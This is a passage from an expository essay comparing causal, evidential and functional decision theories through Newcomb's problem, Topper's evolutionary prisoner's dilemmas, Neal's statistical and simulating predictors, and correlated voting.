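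Fairness, like dominance, seems to favour whichever theory supplies the definition. Yudkowsky suggests that for causal theorists, a problem is fair if the result depends only on the agent's physical act, and not on predictions of it. Causal agents do as well as anyone in such problems. Schwarz points out that Newcomb's problem is unfair by this definition, because the result also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the player can't control. Evidential theorists could instead define fairness by evidential dependence, and then their theory would often do better than its rivals.

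Yudkowsky says the logical theorist counts as fair nearly every problem that the causal theorist does. Suppose a predictor would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the logical agent's algorithm, and only that algorithm, led her to pick up a $20 bill today. A causal agent who finds the bill picks it up and thinks that a logical agent who did the same would be $20 richer too. He therefore considers the problem fair, though the logical agent does not.

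Yudkowsky also argues that his wider class of problems is realistic. A causal theorist might say that the driver in the desert is reading the hitchhiker's face, and that an ideal causal agent would control her face and get the ride. Yudkowsky replies that most people can't control their faces that well, so they can't break the link between what they will do and what the driver sees. This is a good reason to want a theory that covers such cases, but it doesn't show which act the theory should recommend once the hitchhiker is safe.

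### Richer by which measure

The ranking of the theories also depends on how one measures success. The version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows this clearly. With a 99% accurate predictor, the results are:

| | Causal agents | Functional agents |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff when the second box is full | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Payoff when it is empty | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Share who find it full | 1% | 99% |
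| Average payoff | $11,000 | $990,010 |

Causal agents do at least as well as functional agents in each situation, but functional agents do far better on average because they usually face the better situation. Schwarz thinks it makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent with the highest lifetime utility to count this advantage, but he doesn't think it shows which choice is rational. In the comments on his essay, he suggests it would be somewhat better to test which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish causal agents generally win by that standard. He concedes that he can't prove his test is the right one.

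One commenter replied that the situations in which causal agents do better hardly ever arise, as defenders of FDT also say about the bomb. Their rarity matters to the engineer, but it doesn't help someone who is already in such a situation.

Greene explains the disagreement by treating a decision problem as an experiment, in which one changes an independent variable and observes the effect. The experimenter assumes that the agents' beliefs are accurate and that they have unlimited time to think, and excludes problems that reward or punish agents for the theory they use. The result then depends on what she varies:

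- If she varies the act and holds fixed everything it doesn't cause, two-boxing wins with opaque and transparent boxes alike.
- If she varies the act but lets the prediction vary with it, as an evidential theorist would, one-boxing wins with an opaque box and two-boxing with transparent ones.
- If she varies the agent's decision theory, one-boxing wins in both versions.

Smoking gives the better result in the lesion case whether the experimenter varies the act or the theory, since neither affects the lesion. Greene favours varying the theory. Ignorance, weakness and bad luck can all stop people from getting what they want, and it would be odd if rationality were another obstacle. But varying the theory doesn't support everything that logical theorists recommend. If the predictor made her prediction before the player was born, the player's adoption of a theory can't have affected it. Greene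 says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produces agents, not how rational they are. An agent who follows functional decision theory still one-boxes in this case.

Greene also examines earlier theories that tie rationality to success. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that an agent should follow a plan if adopting it earlier would have maximised expected utility, but he didn't say how much earlier. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" keeps the resolutions she has actually made, so she two-boxes if she hears of the predictor only when she reaches the boxes. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" agent follows the strategy she would have chosen with her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. But if she compares strategies by what they cause, she must estimate how likely it was that the prediction had yet to be made, and it is hard to see how she could do so without evidence.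 Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty because it relies on logical dependence instead of time.

### A case where the theory's reach does harm

FDT considers more than what follows from an agent's own character. The agent supposes a different output wherever her decision function runs, which is a disadvantage in Schwarz's Procreation case. In this case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than never have existed. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT.

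Suppose he values a happy life at 100, a miserable one at 60 and never existing at 0, and thinks there is a 20% chance that he would have been born even if FDT had advised against having children. If FDT outputs "have children", he certainly exists and is miserable, for an expected value of 60. If it outputs "don't", he has a 20% chance of a happy life, for an expected value of 20. So he has children. An agent with the same father who follows causal decision theory knows that he already exists, so he stays childless and enjoys a life worth 100.

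A commenter objects that the father must also have had a father who faced this choice, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children. The family would then never have started. Schwarz answers that he didn't mean the dependence to be certain. A son might exist even if his father's theory had advised against children, so the case is possible. He adds that he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better in this case.

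FDT does better in Procreation if one changes the theory of a whole family instead of one member. Sons who follow causal decision theory do well because their fathers followed FDT and had children. If every generation reasoned causally, the family would soon die out, apart from accidental births. Whether FDT does worse in Procreation therefore depends on whether one compares two sons with the same father or two families.

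### Competing populations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had agents compete over many generations, with the successful ones producing more copies. In his prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 7, mutual defection pays each 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. A third of the 10,000 agents always defected (as causal agents would), a third always cooperated, and the rest followed FDT. Each agent received a signal that identified its opponent's type correctly 90% of the time.

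Functional agents cooperated only when the signal indicated that their opponent was also functional. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they came to dominate the population. When the signal was right only 60% of the time, they never cooperated and so did no better than defectors. They began to take over at an accuracy of about 65%. They still took over when the starting population was about 90% causal agents, but only if random mutations occasionally turned one type into another.

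Topper hoped that an experiment of this kind would dissolve some of the philosophical questions. But the experiment scores each type by its average over all its encounters, which presupposes the engineer's measure. It also isn't a fair problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, because a differently built agent that behaved just like the functional agents would send a different signal, and the functional agents would usually defect against it.

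Topper also ran a contest in which players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. With equal numbers of random, causal and functional players, the functional ones guessed 21.05, which was exactly right, and the causal ones guessed 23.68. This is weak evidence against CDT, because Topper's causal players ignored other causal players when estimating the average. A causal agent can try to predict her rivals' guesses even though she can't influence them. Topper himself calls his causal players' behaviour "perhaps rather shallow".

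Schwarz thinks evolution could have produced cooperation without changing people's decision theory, by making them care about each other. In Topper's game, a causal agent who values her opponent's score as much as her own counts mutual cooperation as worth 14 and defecting against a cooperator as worth 11. Against a defector, she counts cooperating as worth 11 and defecting as worth 8, so she always cooperates. Similarly, a proud or vengeful agent would rather face ruin than pay a blackmailer. Such desires might work well in ordinary life, but in Topper's environment the altruistic agent would behave like the unconditional cooperators, who scored lowest. To do as well as the functional agents, she would have to care mainly about people likely to cooperate with her.

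### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander takes the viewpoint of a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, for example through education. He measures a theory d by E(U(d)), the average utility that would result if everyone followed it. He also proposes "personal decision theory", which tells each agent to choose the act that gives her the highest expected utility, whereas CDT, as he defines it, uses the population average.

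For example, suppose that smoking would make 60% of people happy and the rest miserable, and that abstaining would make the 60% miserable and the rest happy. If everyone follows CDT in Sjölander's sense, everyone smokes and 60% are happy. If everyone follows personal decision theory and knows which group they belong to, everyone is happy. Sjölander proves that his theory, personal decision theory, is optimal under two assumptions. The first is that the agents' models are correct, which for his theory means that each agent knows exactly what each act would bring her. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends.

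The second assumption fails in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can detect which theory the player follows or the effects of following that theory. Personal decision theory then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and its followers can end up with less money than EDT's. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if the policymaker imposes CDT instead of EDT. Imposing CDT is better if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual amounts. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT is better by $1,000 per player. If she is 99% accurate under either theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT is better by $979,000. Any other theory that always recommends one-boxing gives the same result as EDT if the predictor is equally accurate about its followers.

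### Whether a causal agent would keep her own theory

Logical theorists also argue that causal agents don't want to remain causal agents. Yudkowsky describes one who knows that a predictor is coming. She pays an assistant $100 to stand by and threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. After the prediction, she unexpectedly gets a chance to send the assistant away for another $100. She pays, although she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, and she leaves with $800.

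Suppose that at 7 a.m. she gains the ability to rewrite her own decision procedure, and that she will face Newcomb's problem at 9. She wants her new procedure to take one box if the predictor will scan her brain at 8, because the rewrite will affect the prediction, but both boxes if it scanned her brain at 6. The predictor is equally good at foreseeing her rewrite in both cases. She also wants the new procedure to cooperate with a clone made after 7 but defect against one made before, even though the earlier clone rewrites itself in the same way at 7. Logical theorists call the resulting procedure "Son-of-CDT".

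A logical agent has no such wish to change. Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems", so even an agent holding a blackmail letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT for a moment. Yudkowsky admits that stability isn't enough to make a theory right. An agent following "alphabetical decision theory" would also choose to keep it, since its name comes first alphabetically. He counts stability in favour of logical decision theory only because he thinks the theory also gets good results and requires no false beliefs.

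Causal theorists can explain why 7 a.m. matters. The agent first becomes able to change her procedure then, and her decision to change it can affect only what happens afterwards. It is no stranger for her to treat the two scans differently than to lock her door to prevent future burglaries but not past ones. The result looks arbitrary only to someone who already thinks she should count all the consequences of her procedure, including those before 7 a.m.

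### The best disposition and the best act

The general causal reply is that "What kind of agent is it best to be?" and "What is it best to do?" are different questions. William MacAskill defends a version of this reply in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, where he suggests applying causal reasoning separately to acts, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate. A disposition to one-box is best if the agent can acquire it before the prediction, but two-boxing is still the best act afterwards. Similarly, a prize for believing that the moon is made of cheese might make the belief worth acquiring, but it wouldn't be evidence that the belief is true.

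A logical theorist can answer that beliefs have to fit the facts, whereas the purpose of a decision is to get what the agent wants. If a decision procedure reliably gets her less of what she wants, it is harder to say what makes it rational. Yudkowsky also objects that the causal view needs two separate accounts, one of rational decisions and another of the irrational procedure that a rational agent would force on her future self, whereas logical decision theory uses one principle for both.

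The single principle is simpler, but the causal view is consistent. Both sides agree on much of what an engineer should do. If she is designing a program that others will inspect before they deal with it, causal reasoning supports making it one-box. The two sides still disagree about predictions made before she could affect the design, and about whether to call the program's choice rational when it gives up $1,000.

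The proposal to explain FDT's recommendations as cooperation with one's past self accepts this division and treats logical decision theory as a theory of commitment. Decision theory is then about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about how an agent should bind her future self to make irrational ones. Anyone can begin by resolving now to act, in every future case, the way she would have wanted to commit herself to act.

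This gives causal theorists a reason to follow many of the recommendations they reject as accounts of rational choice. But the reason applies only to predictions made after an agent makes the resolution. If the predictor studied her before then, she could justify one-boxing only by extending the resolution to cases where making it gains her nothing, and a causal agent has no reason to do that. According to the proposal, this hardly matters for human beings, because nobody has studied their earlier selves closely enough to foresee whether they would make such a resolution. A program couldn't rely on this reply if its developers had kept a copy from before it made the resolution.

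## Whether the answer depends on how the predictor works

Most statements of Newcomb's problem give the predictor's accuracy but not his method. In the version James Joyce uses, the predictor is a psychologist who may know of a gene that settles the player's choice, or may rely on her childhood or her answers to an inkblot test. Evidential theorists need to know only how accurate he is, and causal theorists hold his prediction fixed however he reached it. Logical theorists must also ask whether the prediction depended on the player's decision procedure.

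Three predictors could each be right 99% of the time using different methods. One checks whether the player has a gene that is common among one-boxers. Another studies how she reasons and works out what she will conclude. The last runs a detailed simulation of her and observes what it chooses.

| How the predictor works | Evidential agent | Logical agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a gene | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
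| Reasons about her procedure | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| Simulates her | One box | One box | Two boxes, unless she might be the simulation |

An agent who follows logical decision theory takes one box if the predictor reasons about her decision procedure or simulates it, because the prediction would have been different if the procedure had produced a different output. If the predictor relies on a gene instead, she takes both boxes, because her gene would have been the same whatever the procedure's output, as the lesion would be in the smoking lesion problem.

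In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett makes a similar distinction using only causation. Barnett's theory evaluates a choice by the causal consequences of being the kind of agent who makes it. Being that kind of agent influences a prediction, but not a lesion that was there beforehand. Barnett also discusses David Lewis's point that running a replica of someone is a clear way to predict her, and concludes that a theory should count predictors if and only if it counts simulations.

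This distinction doesn't quite match the ordinary meaning of "predictor". A psychologist who relies only on a gene is making a prediction, but the gene comes before the player's character, just as the lesion does. Barnett recommends taking one box in Joyce's version, which allows for such a psychologist, but the reasoning about the lesion seems to favour taking both.

### A small change in the mechanism

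William MacAskill objects that functional decision theory makes the right choice change abruptly for no good reason. He starts with a physical process, like the lesion, that influences both what people choose and whether their opaque box is full. In this case, an agent following the theory takes both boxes. He then makes the process gradually more complicated until it amounts to someone making predictions, and the agent takes only the opaque box. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must have switched the theory's recommendation, and MacAskill finds it very implausible that such a change could affect what the agent ought to do.

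Other critics compare two cases. In one, the predictor reads a gene. In the other, he simulates the player, but the simulation goes wrong for exactly those people whose choice doesn't match their gene. He therefore makes the same predictions and fills the boxes the same way in both cases, yet an agent following functional decision theory supposedly takes two boxes in the first and one in the second.

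A defender can deny that she treats these cases differently. If the simulation always agrees with the gene, its choice doesn't respond to what her theory recommends, so she should take both boxes in each case. This answers the critics' example by conceding that a simulation matters only if its output follows hers.

The natural reply to MacAskill's gradual series is that dependence comes in degrees. Let d be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, supposing the agent's procedure outputs "one box", minus the same probability supposing it outputs "two boxes". One-boxing then gains d × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so she takes one box if d is above 0.1%. As the mechanism changes, d can rise smoothly. Her choice switches at 0.1%, but the two options have equal scores there, so near that point her choice makes little difference to her expected payoff. An evidential agent's choice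 switches in the same way when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%.

The threshold is so low that a logical agent who doesn't know the predictor's method will nearly always take one box. Suppose she assigns a 99% probability to the predictor reading a gene and 1% to it running a simulation that is 99% accurate. Then d is 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.98%, and one-boxing earns $8,800 more on average.

This makes the jump much less troubling only if d has a definite value halfway along MacAskill's series, and logical theorists can't yet say what that value would be.

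### A predictor that someone could build

A predictor who relies on statistics needs no technology that doesn't already exist. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes how a rich and unscrupulous person could become one:

1. He sorts possible players into categories. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone was born in North America, has taken a philosophy course, is under 180 cm tall and has a brain larger than 1,300 cubic centimetres, give 16 categories.
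2. He finds out how often people in each category take one box. Answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable, so he convinces a sample of people that they are playing for real against a predictor with a certain accuracy. He may have to bribe others to say that he predicted them correctly.
3. He checks whether the results would let him achieve the accuracy he claimed. If not, he tries a lower figure on new people until his claim matches what he can do.
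4. He then plays honestly, with an accuracy that the players have good reason to believe.

The predictor also has to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, which may require him to make some predictions at random. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicts the more common choice in each category, he correctly predicts 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If he instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, he correctly predicts 77% of each group.

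Neal hasn't built such a predictor, so the figures are only illustrative. But 77% is far above the evidential threshold of 50.05%. At that accuracy, an evidential agent values taking one box at $770,000 and taking both at $231,000.

There is a little experimental evidence that people are predictable in this way. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers about prisoner's dilemmas. The program didn't exist, and 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule, based on those earlier answers, that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal warns that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

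A player's choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box only if she doesn't already know too much. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so before she chooses, she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, so even an evidential agent takes both.

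Neal calculates that a player should trust the predictor's stated accuracy in her own case if she doesn't know which category of player she belongs to, or if nothing she knows distinguishes that category from the others. Otherwise the figure can be badly wrong for her. In one example, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, but a player who knows she is in the smaller of two categories, and has certain prior beliefs about both, should think it only 29% likely that he foresaw her taking both boxes.

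### Why Neal takes both boxes

Neal thinks a player facing this kind of predictor should take both boxes. He starts from the smoking lesion, where almost everyone would smoke, and changes the case step by step. He first supposes that everyone has an equally strong desire to smoke, and the lesion works by inclining people towards a decision rule that favours smoking. The tickle defence then fails, because the agent has no special craving to notice. Smoking is evidence that she will get cancer, but Neal thinks she should still smoke, since not smoking wouldn't remove the lesion.

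The case of a statistical predictor differs from the lesion case mainly in that the common causes are more numerous and harder to identify. Neal imagines a predictor who is right 80% of the time in a town of Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records, restaurant orders or bowling scores. Neal thinks a player who knew exactly how these things were connected with her choice and the prediction would see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds whatever the connections are, she should also take both boxes when she doesn't know them.

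John Pollock gave a simpler argument of this kind in 2010. Suppose a gene accounts for the predictor's success, and a player can be tested for it after the predictor has filled the boxes. Whichever variant she has, she should take both boxes once she knows the result, so Pollock concludes that she should also take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because her choice is evidence of what is in the opaque box only until she learns the result. He argues that Pollock can treat this change as irrelevant to what she should do only by assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong.

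Neal answers by moving the test to the lesion case. He thinks an evidential agent would pay to learn whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational. But with the usual payoffs, she would refuse the test. If she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, and choosing to take the test is no evidence either way, then testing and smoking is worth about $501,000 to her, while refraining without a test is worth $990,000. She might even pay to avoid the test, so Neal can still object to how she treats information.

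His argument from unknown causes is open to Ahmed's reply too, because it is another dominance argument and an evidential agent thinks her choice is evidence about which causes are at work. Its concrete details make it harder to imagine that her choice controls the box. They are likely to sway people who one-box because they picture an almost magical predictor, but not those who accept evidential reasoning on principle.

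### One prediction for everyone

In Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box and makes no prediction about the individual player. If the share is more than half, he puts $1,000,000 in everyone's opaque box, and otherwise he leaves them all empty. The player learns only that the share is either 80% or 20%.

Suppose she starts out thinking that these are equally likely, and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, Bayes's rule gives the probability that most people do:

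(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if she takes both boxes, she should be 80% confident that most people do. An evidential agent therefore values taking one box at $800,000 and taking both at $201,000, so she takes one, while a causal agent still takes both.

The question "Why ain'cha rich?" seems to lose its force here within a single population. Either everyone gets the million or nobody does, so two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, unlike in the usual problem. But one-boxers can still be richer on average across populations. Suppose there are two equally large towns, one with 80% one-boxers, where everyone gets the million, and one with 20%, where nobody does. Across both towns, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. A causal theorist will answer that a person's choice of boxes doesn't affect which town she lives in.

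It is less clear what a logical agent should do when the predictor uses statistics. Neal points out that if agents who follow functional decision theory take both boxes, one-boxers will end up richer, and the theory's defenders can no longer claim that it succeeds where causal decision theory fails. If they take one box, they must suppose that the earlier players, whose choices produced the statistics, would also have chosen differently, which Neal calls "a rather extravagant hypothetical".

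A prediction based on other players' choices can more plausibly depend on the agent's procedure if many of those players decided in the same way as she does. Suppose that a third of the population uses her procedure and the rest are evenly split. If the procedure outputs "one box", two-thirds of the population takes one box and everyone gets the million. If it outputs "two boxes", only a third takes one box and nobody gets it. The prediction then depends on her procedure even though the predictor has never studied her, so by her own theory she should take one box. If hardly anyone shares her procedure, she should take both. A predictor who uses statistics can therefore resemble either the lesion or the simulator, depending on whose choices he counted.

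### When the player might be the simulation

Neal thinks that a predictor can't reach an accuracy like 99.99% by sorting players into categories. A player's choice might depend on whether she happens to remember something, or on whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation. To predict such things, he argues, the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts and surroundings in detail.

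Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulation is conscious and has the same kind of experience as the player. Someone who is deliberating about the boxes can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation, and this changes what her choice might cause. A causal agent who thinks the two are equally likely, and who wants the real player to have the money either way, reasons as follows:

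- If she is the real player, taking one box costs $1,000, whatever is in the other box.
- If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real opaque box. The real player then gets $1,000,000 more, whatever the real player chooses.

The expected gain from taking one box is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500

The dominance argument no longer applies, because two-boxing is better only if the agent is real rather than simulated. An evidential agent gets $999,000 multiplied by the predictor's accuracy, or about $998,900 at 99.99%. This is roughly twice the causal agent's figure, because the evidential agent also treats her choice as evidence of what her counterpart does, whereas the causal agent counts only the effect of her own choice.

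The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a version of this argument in 2005, and Neal made one in 2006. Lewis suggested in 1979 that a predictor could work by making a replica of the player, but Neal remarks that Lewis seems not to have noticed that the player might be the replica.

The result survives much weaker assumptions than Neal's. Let s be the agent's confidence that she is the simulation, and k the value she would place, as the simulation, on a dollar for the real player. She should take one box whenever

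s × k × 1,000,000 > (1 − s) × 1,000

With full concern (k = 1), she needs to be only about 0.1% confident that she is the simulation. If she is 50% confident, a concern of a tenth of a cent per dollar (k = 0.001) is enough.

But if s or k is zero, the causal agent takes both boxes. Some critics say they know that they are conscious and the predictor's algorithm isn't. Neal accepts that if a simulation couldn't have experiences, he would treat it like a prediction from categories and take both boxes. One reply is that a person's certainty that she is conscious may affect her decision. A simulation without that certainty may not predict her well, and if the simulation has it too, the certainty doesn't prove that she is real.

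The other objection is that decision theory usually takes an agent to be self-interested, and the simulation presumably ceases to exist once it has chosen, so it has no obvious reason to care how much money the real player gets. Neal finds such indifference bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. He argues that a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" and not about people very like her would have no reason to care about her own future. But people may care about their future selves because those selves will continue their present lives, not because of resemblance. The real player will not continue the simulation's life. A selfish agent of this kind is unusual but not obviously confused, and under causal decision theory she should still take both boxes.

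Neal also admits that the uncertainty may conflict with the original problem, in which the player is sure that the predictor has already filled the boxes. If it does, he would say that Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible.

Neal's claim that accurate prediction requires simulation is harder to accept for programs, because FairBot can prove what some opponents will do without running them. He sets artificial players aside as a separate problem, though he notes that a predictor could easily copy one and run the copy on a faster computer. For people, he leaves open whether a model could be too accurate to count as a statistical category but too crude to be conscious. If such models are possible, the two theories still disagree about predictors that use them, since a causal agent would take both boxes and a logical agent would take one.

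The method of prediction also matters in Ahmed's case of the player who must bet on whether the prediction was right. A causal player who compares whole plans always bets "wrong", but she can't settle how many boxes to take because, as in Death in Damascus, leaning towards either choice makes the other look better. Neal imagines her pressing a button that switches her choice back and forth until a hidden timer stops her. Her final choice is effectively random, so the predictor couldn't rely on statistics about people like her and would have to simulate her. He argues that a causal agent who might be the simulation would take one box and bet "right", as an evidential agent would, and expect nearly $125.

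Neal wonders whether the same argument would rule out Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, who profits from buyers who follow causal decision theory. That looks doubtful, because her scheme needs predictions only slightly better than chance.

### People who are similar but not copies

Prisoner's dilemmas between real people fall between the exact-twin case and the gene case. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged for their employer to pay the other $1,000,000. At the last moment, each can cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. The payoffs are the same as for the twins, but Alice knows little about Sue except that they are the same sort of person.

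If Alice doesn't know how many such people cooperate, her own choice is some evidence about Sue's. Suppose she has in effect seen 100 people in this position, half of whom cooperated. Her own choice adds one more case, so her estimate of the chance that Sue cooperates becomes 51/101 if she cooperates and 50/101 if she defects. This difference of about one percentage point is worth $9,900 to her, so an evidential agent gives up the $1,000 and cooperates. Neal calculates that she would do so unless she had the equivalent of about 1,000 observations.

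Lewis thought that each prisoner could be a rough simulation of the other. Neal objects that Sue is no better a simulation of Alice than of any other embezzler, so the case is closer to his impersonal problem. He thinks both should defect, because within any one population cooperators end up $1,000 poorer than defectors on average. In his view, people feel that the two should cooperate because they morally object to the players' complete selfishness.

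A logical agent has to separate the correlation due to shared reasoning from the correlation due to other causes. If Alice and Sue are alike only because the same schooling made them both trusting, their similarity gives Alice no reason to cooperate. But if even a fifth of her one-point shift comes from their working through the same reasoning, cooperating gains her $2,000 and costs $1,000. At these stakes, a small overlap in reasoning is enough to justify cooperating, though Alice would find the overlap hard to measure.

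### Counting correlated voters

Elections raise the same question on a larger scale. Yudkowsky describes one in which Kang loses to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. A Kang supporter who stayed at home can say that her vote would have changed nothing, since Kang would still have lost with 50,221. Yudkowsky thinks it is odd that, by this reasoning, each of Kang's voters decided the election if he wins by 8,001 votes to 8,000, but none of them did if he wins by 8,003 to 8,000.

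A logical agent counts everyone whose decision follows from the same reasoning. Yudkowsky suggests there might be another 900 such people. If they all support Kang and stayed at home, Kang would have won with 51,121 votes had their shared procedure led them to vote. Yudkowsky sees no reason for a voter to ignore her connection with people who think as she does, if it is real.

Suppose that without these 901 people, every result from a 5,000-vote win to a 5,000-vote loss is equally likely. One vote then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the election, while 901 votes have about a 9% chance. If victory is worth $1,000 to the voter, her vote is worth about 10 cents on the causal count and $90 on the logical one. If she values the time it takes to vote at $10, voting is worthwhile only on the logical count.

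Neal argues that a purely selfish voter should stay at home. He compares voting to his impersonal problem by imagining a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote "yes". A supporter's decision to vote is evidence that a large share of them will vote "yes", just as taking one box is evidence that most people do. In both cases, he thinks, the person choosing should ignore evidence about something she has almost no power to change. An altruistic voter may still have a causal reason to vote. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan showed in 2007 that although the chance of deciding an election falls as the electorate grows, the total benefit to other people rises in proportion to its size.

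Neal also describes an election in which this evidence points the other way. A voter supports the liberal candidate because she is tolerant, but she is also conscientious, and most conscientious people are conservative. She thinks conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as she does, so if she votes, she should expect more conservatives to vote too. Neal finds it bizarre that, under evidential decision theory, she should therefore stay at home even if voting is no trouble.

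Neal aims this example at evidential theorists, but it also raises a difficulty for the logical case for voting. Suppose the 900 people who reason like her include 600 conservatives and 300 liberals. If their common procedure outputs "vote", the liberals, including her, gain 301 votes and the conservatives gain 600. She would do better to stay home, for nearly the same reason that Neal finds bizarre.

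A logical theorist can reply that the voter's political aims are part of her decision function, so the conservatives are using a different function and she should count only the 300 liberals. That restores her reason to vote. But the conservatives weigh the effort of voting and the likely turnout as she does, and she could equally describe them as running the same procedure with a different candidate filled in. Her decision depends on which description she uses, and functional decision theory has no rule for choosing between the two.
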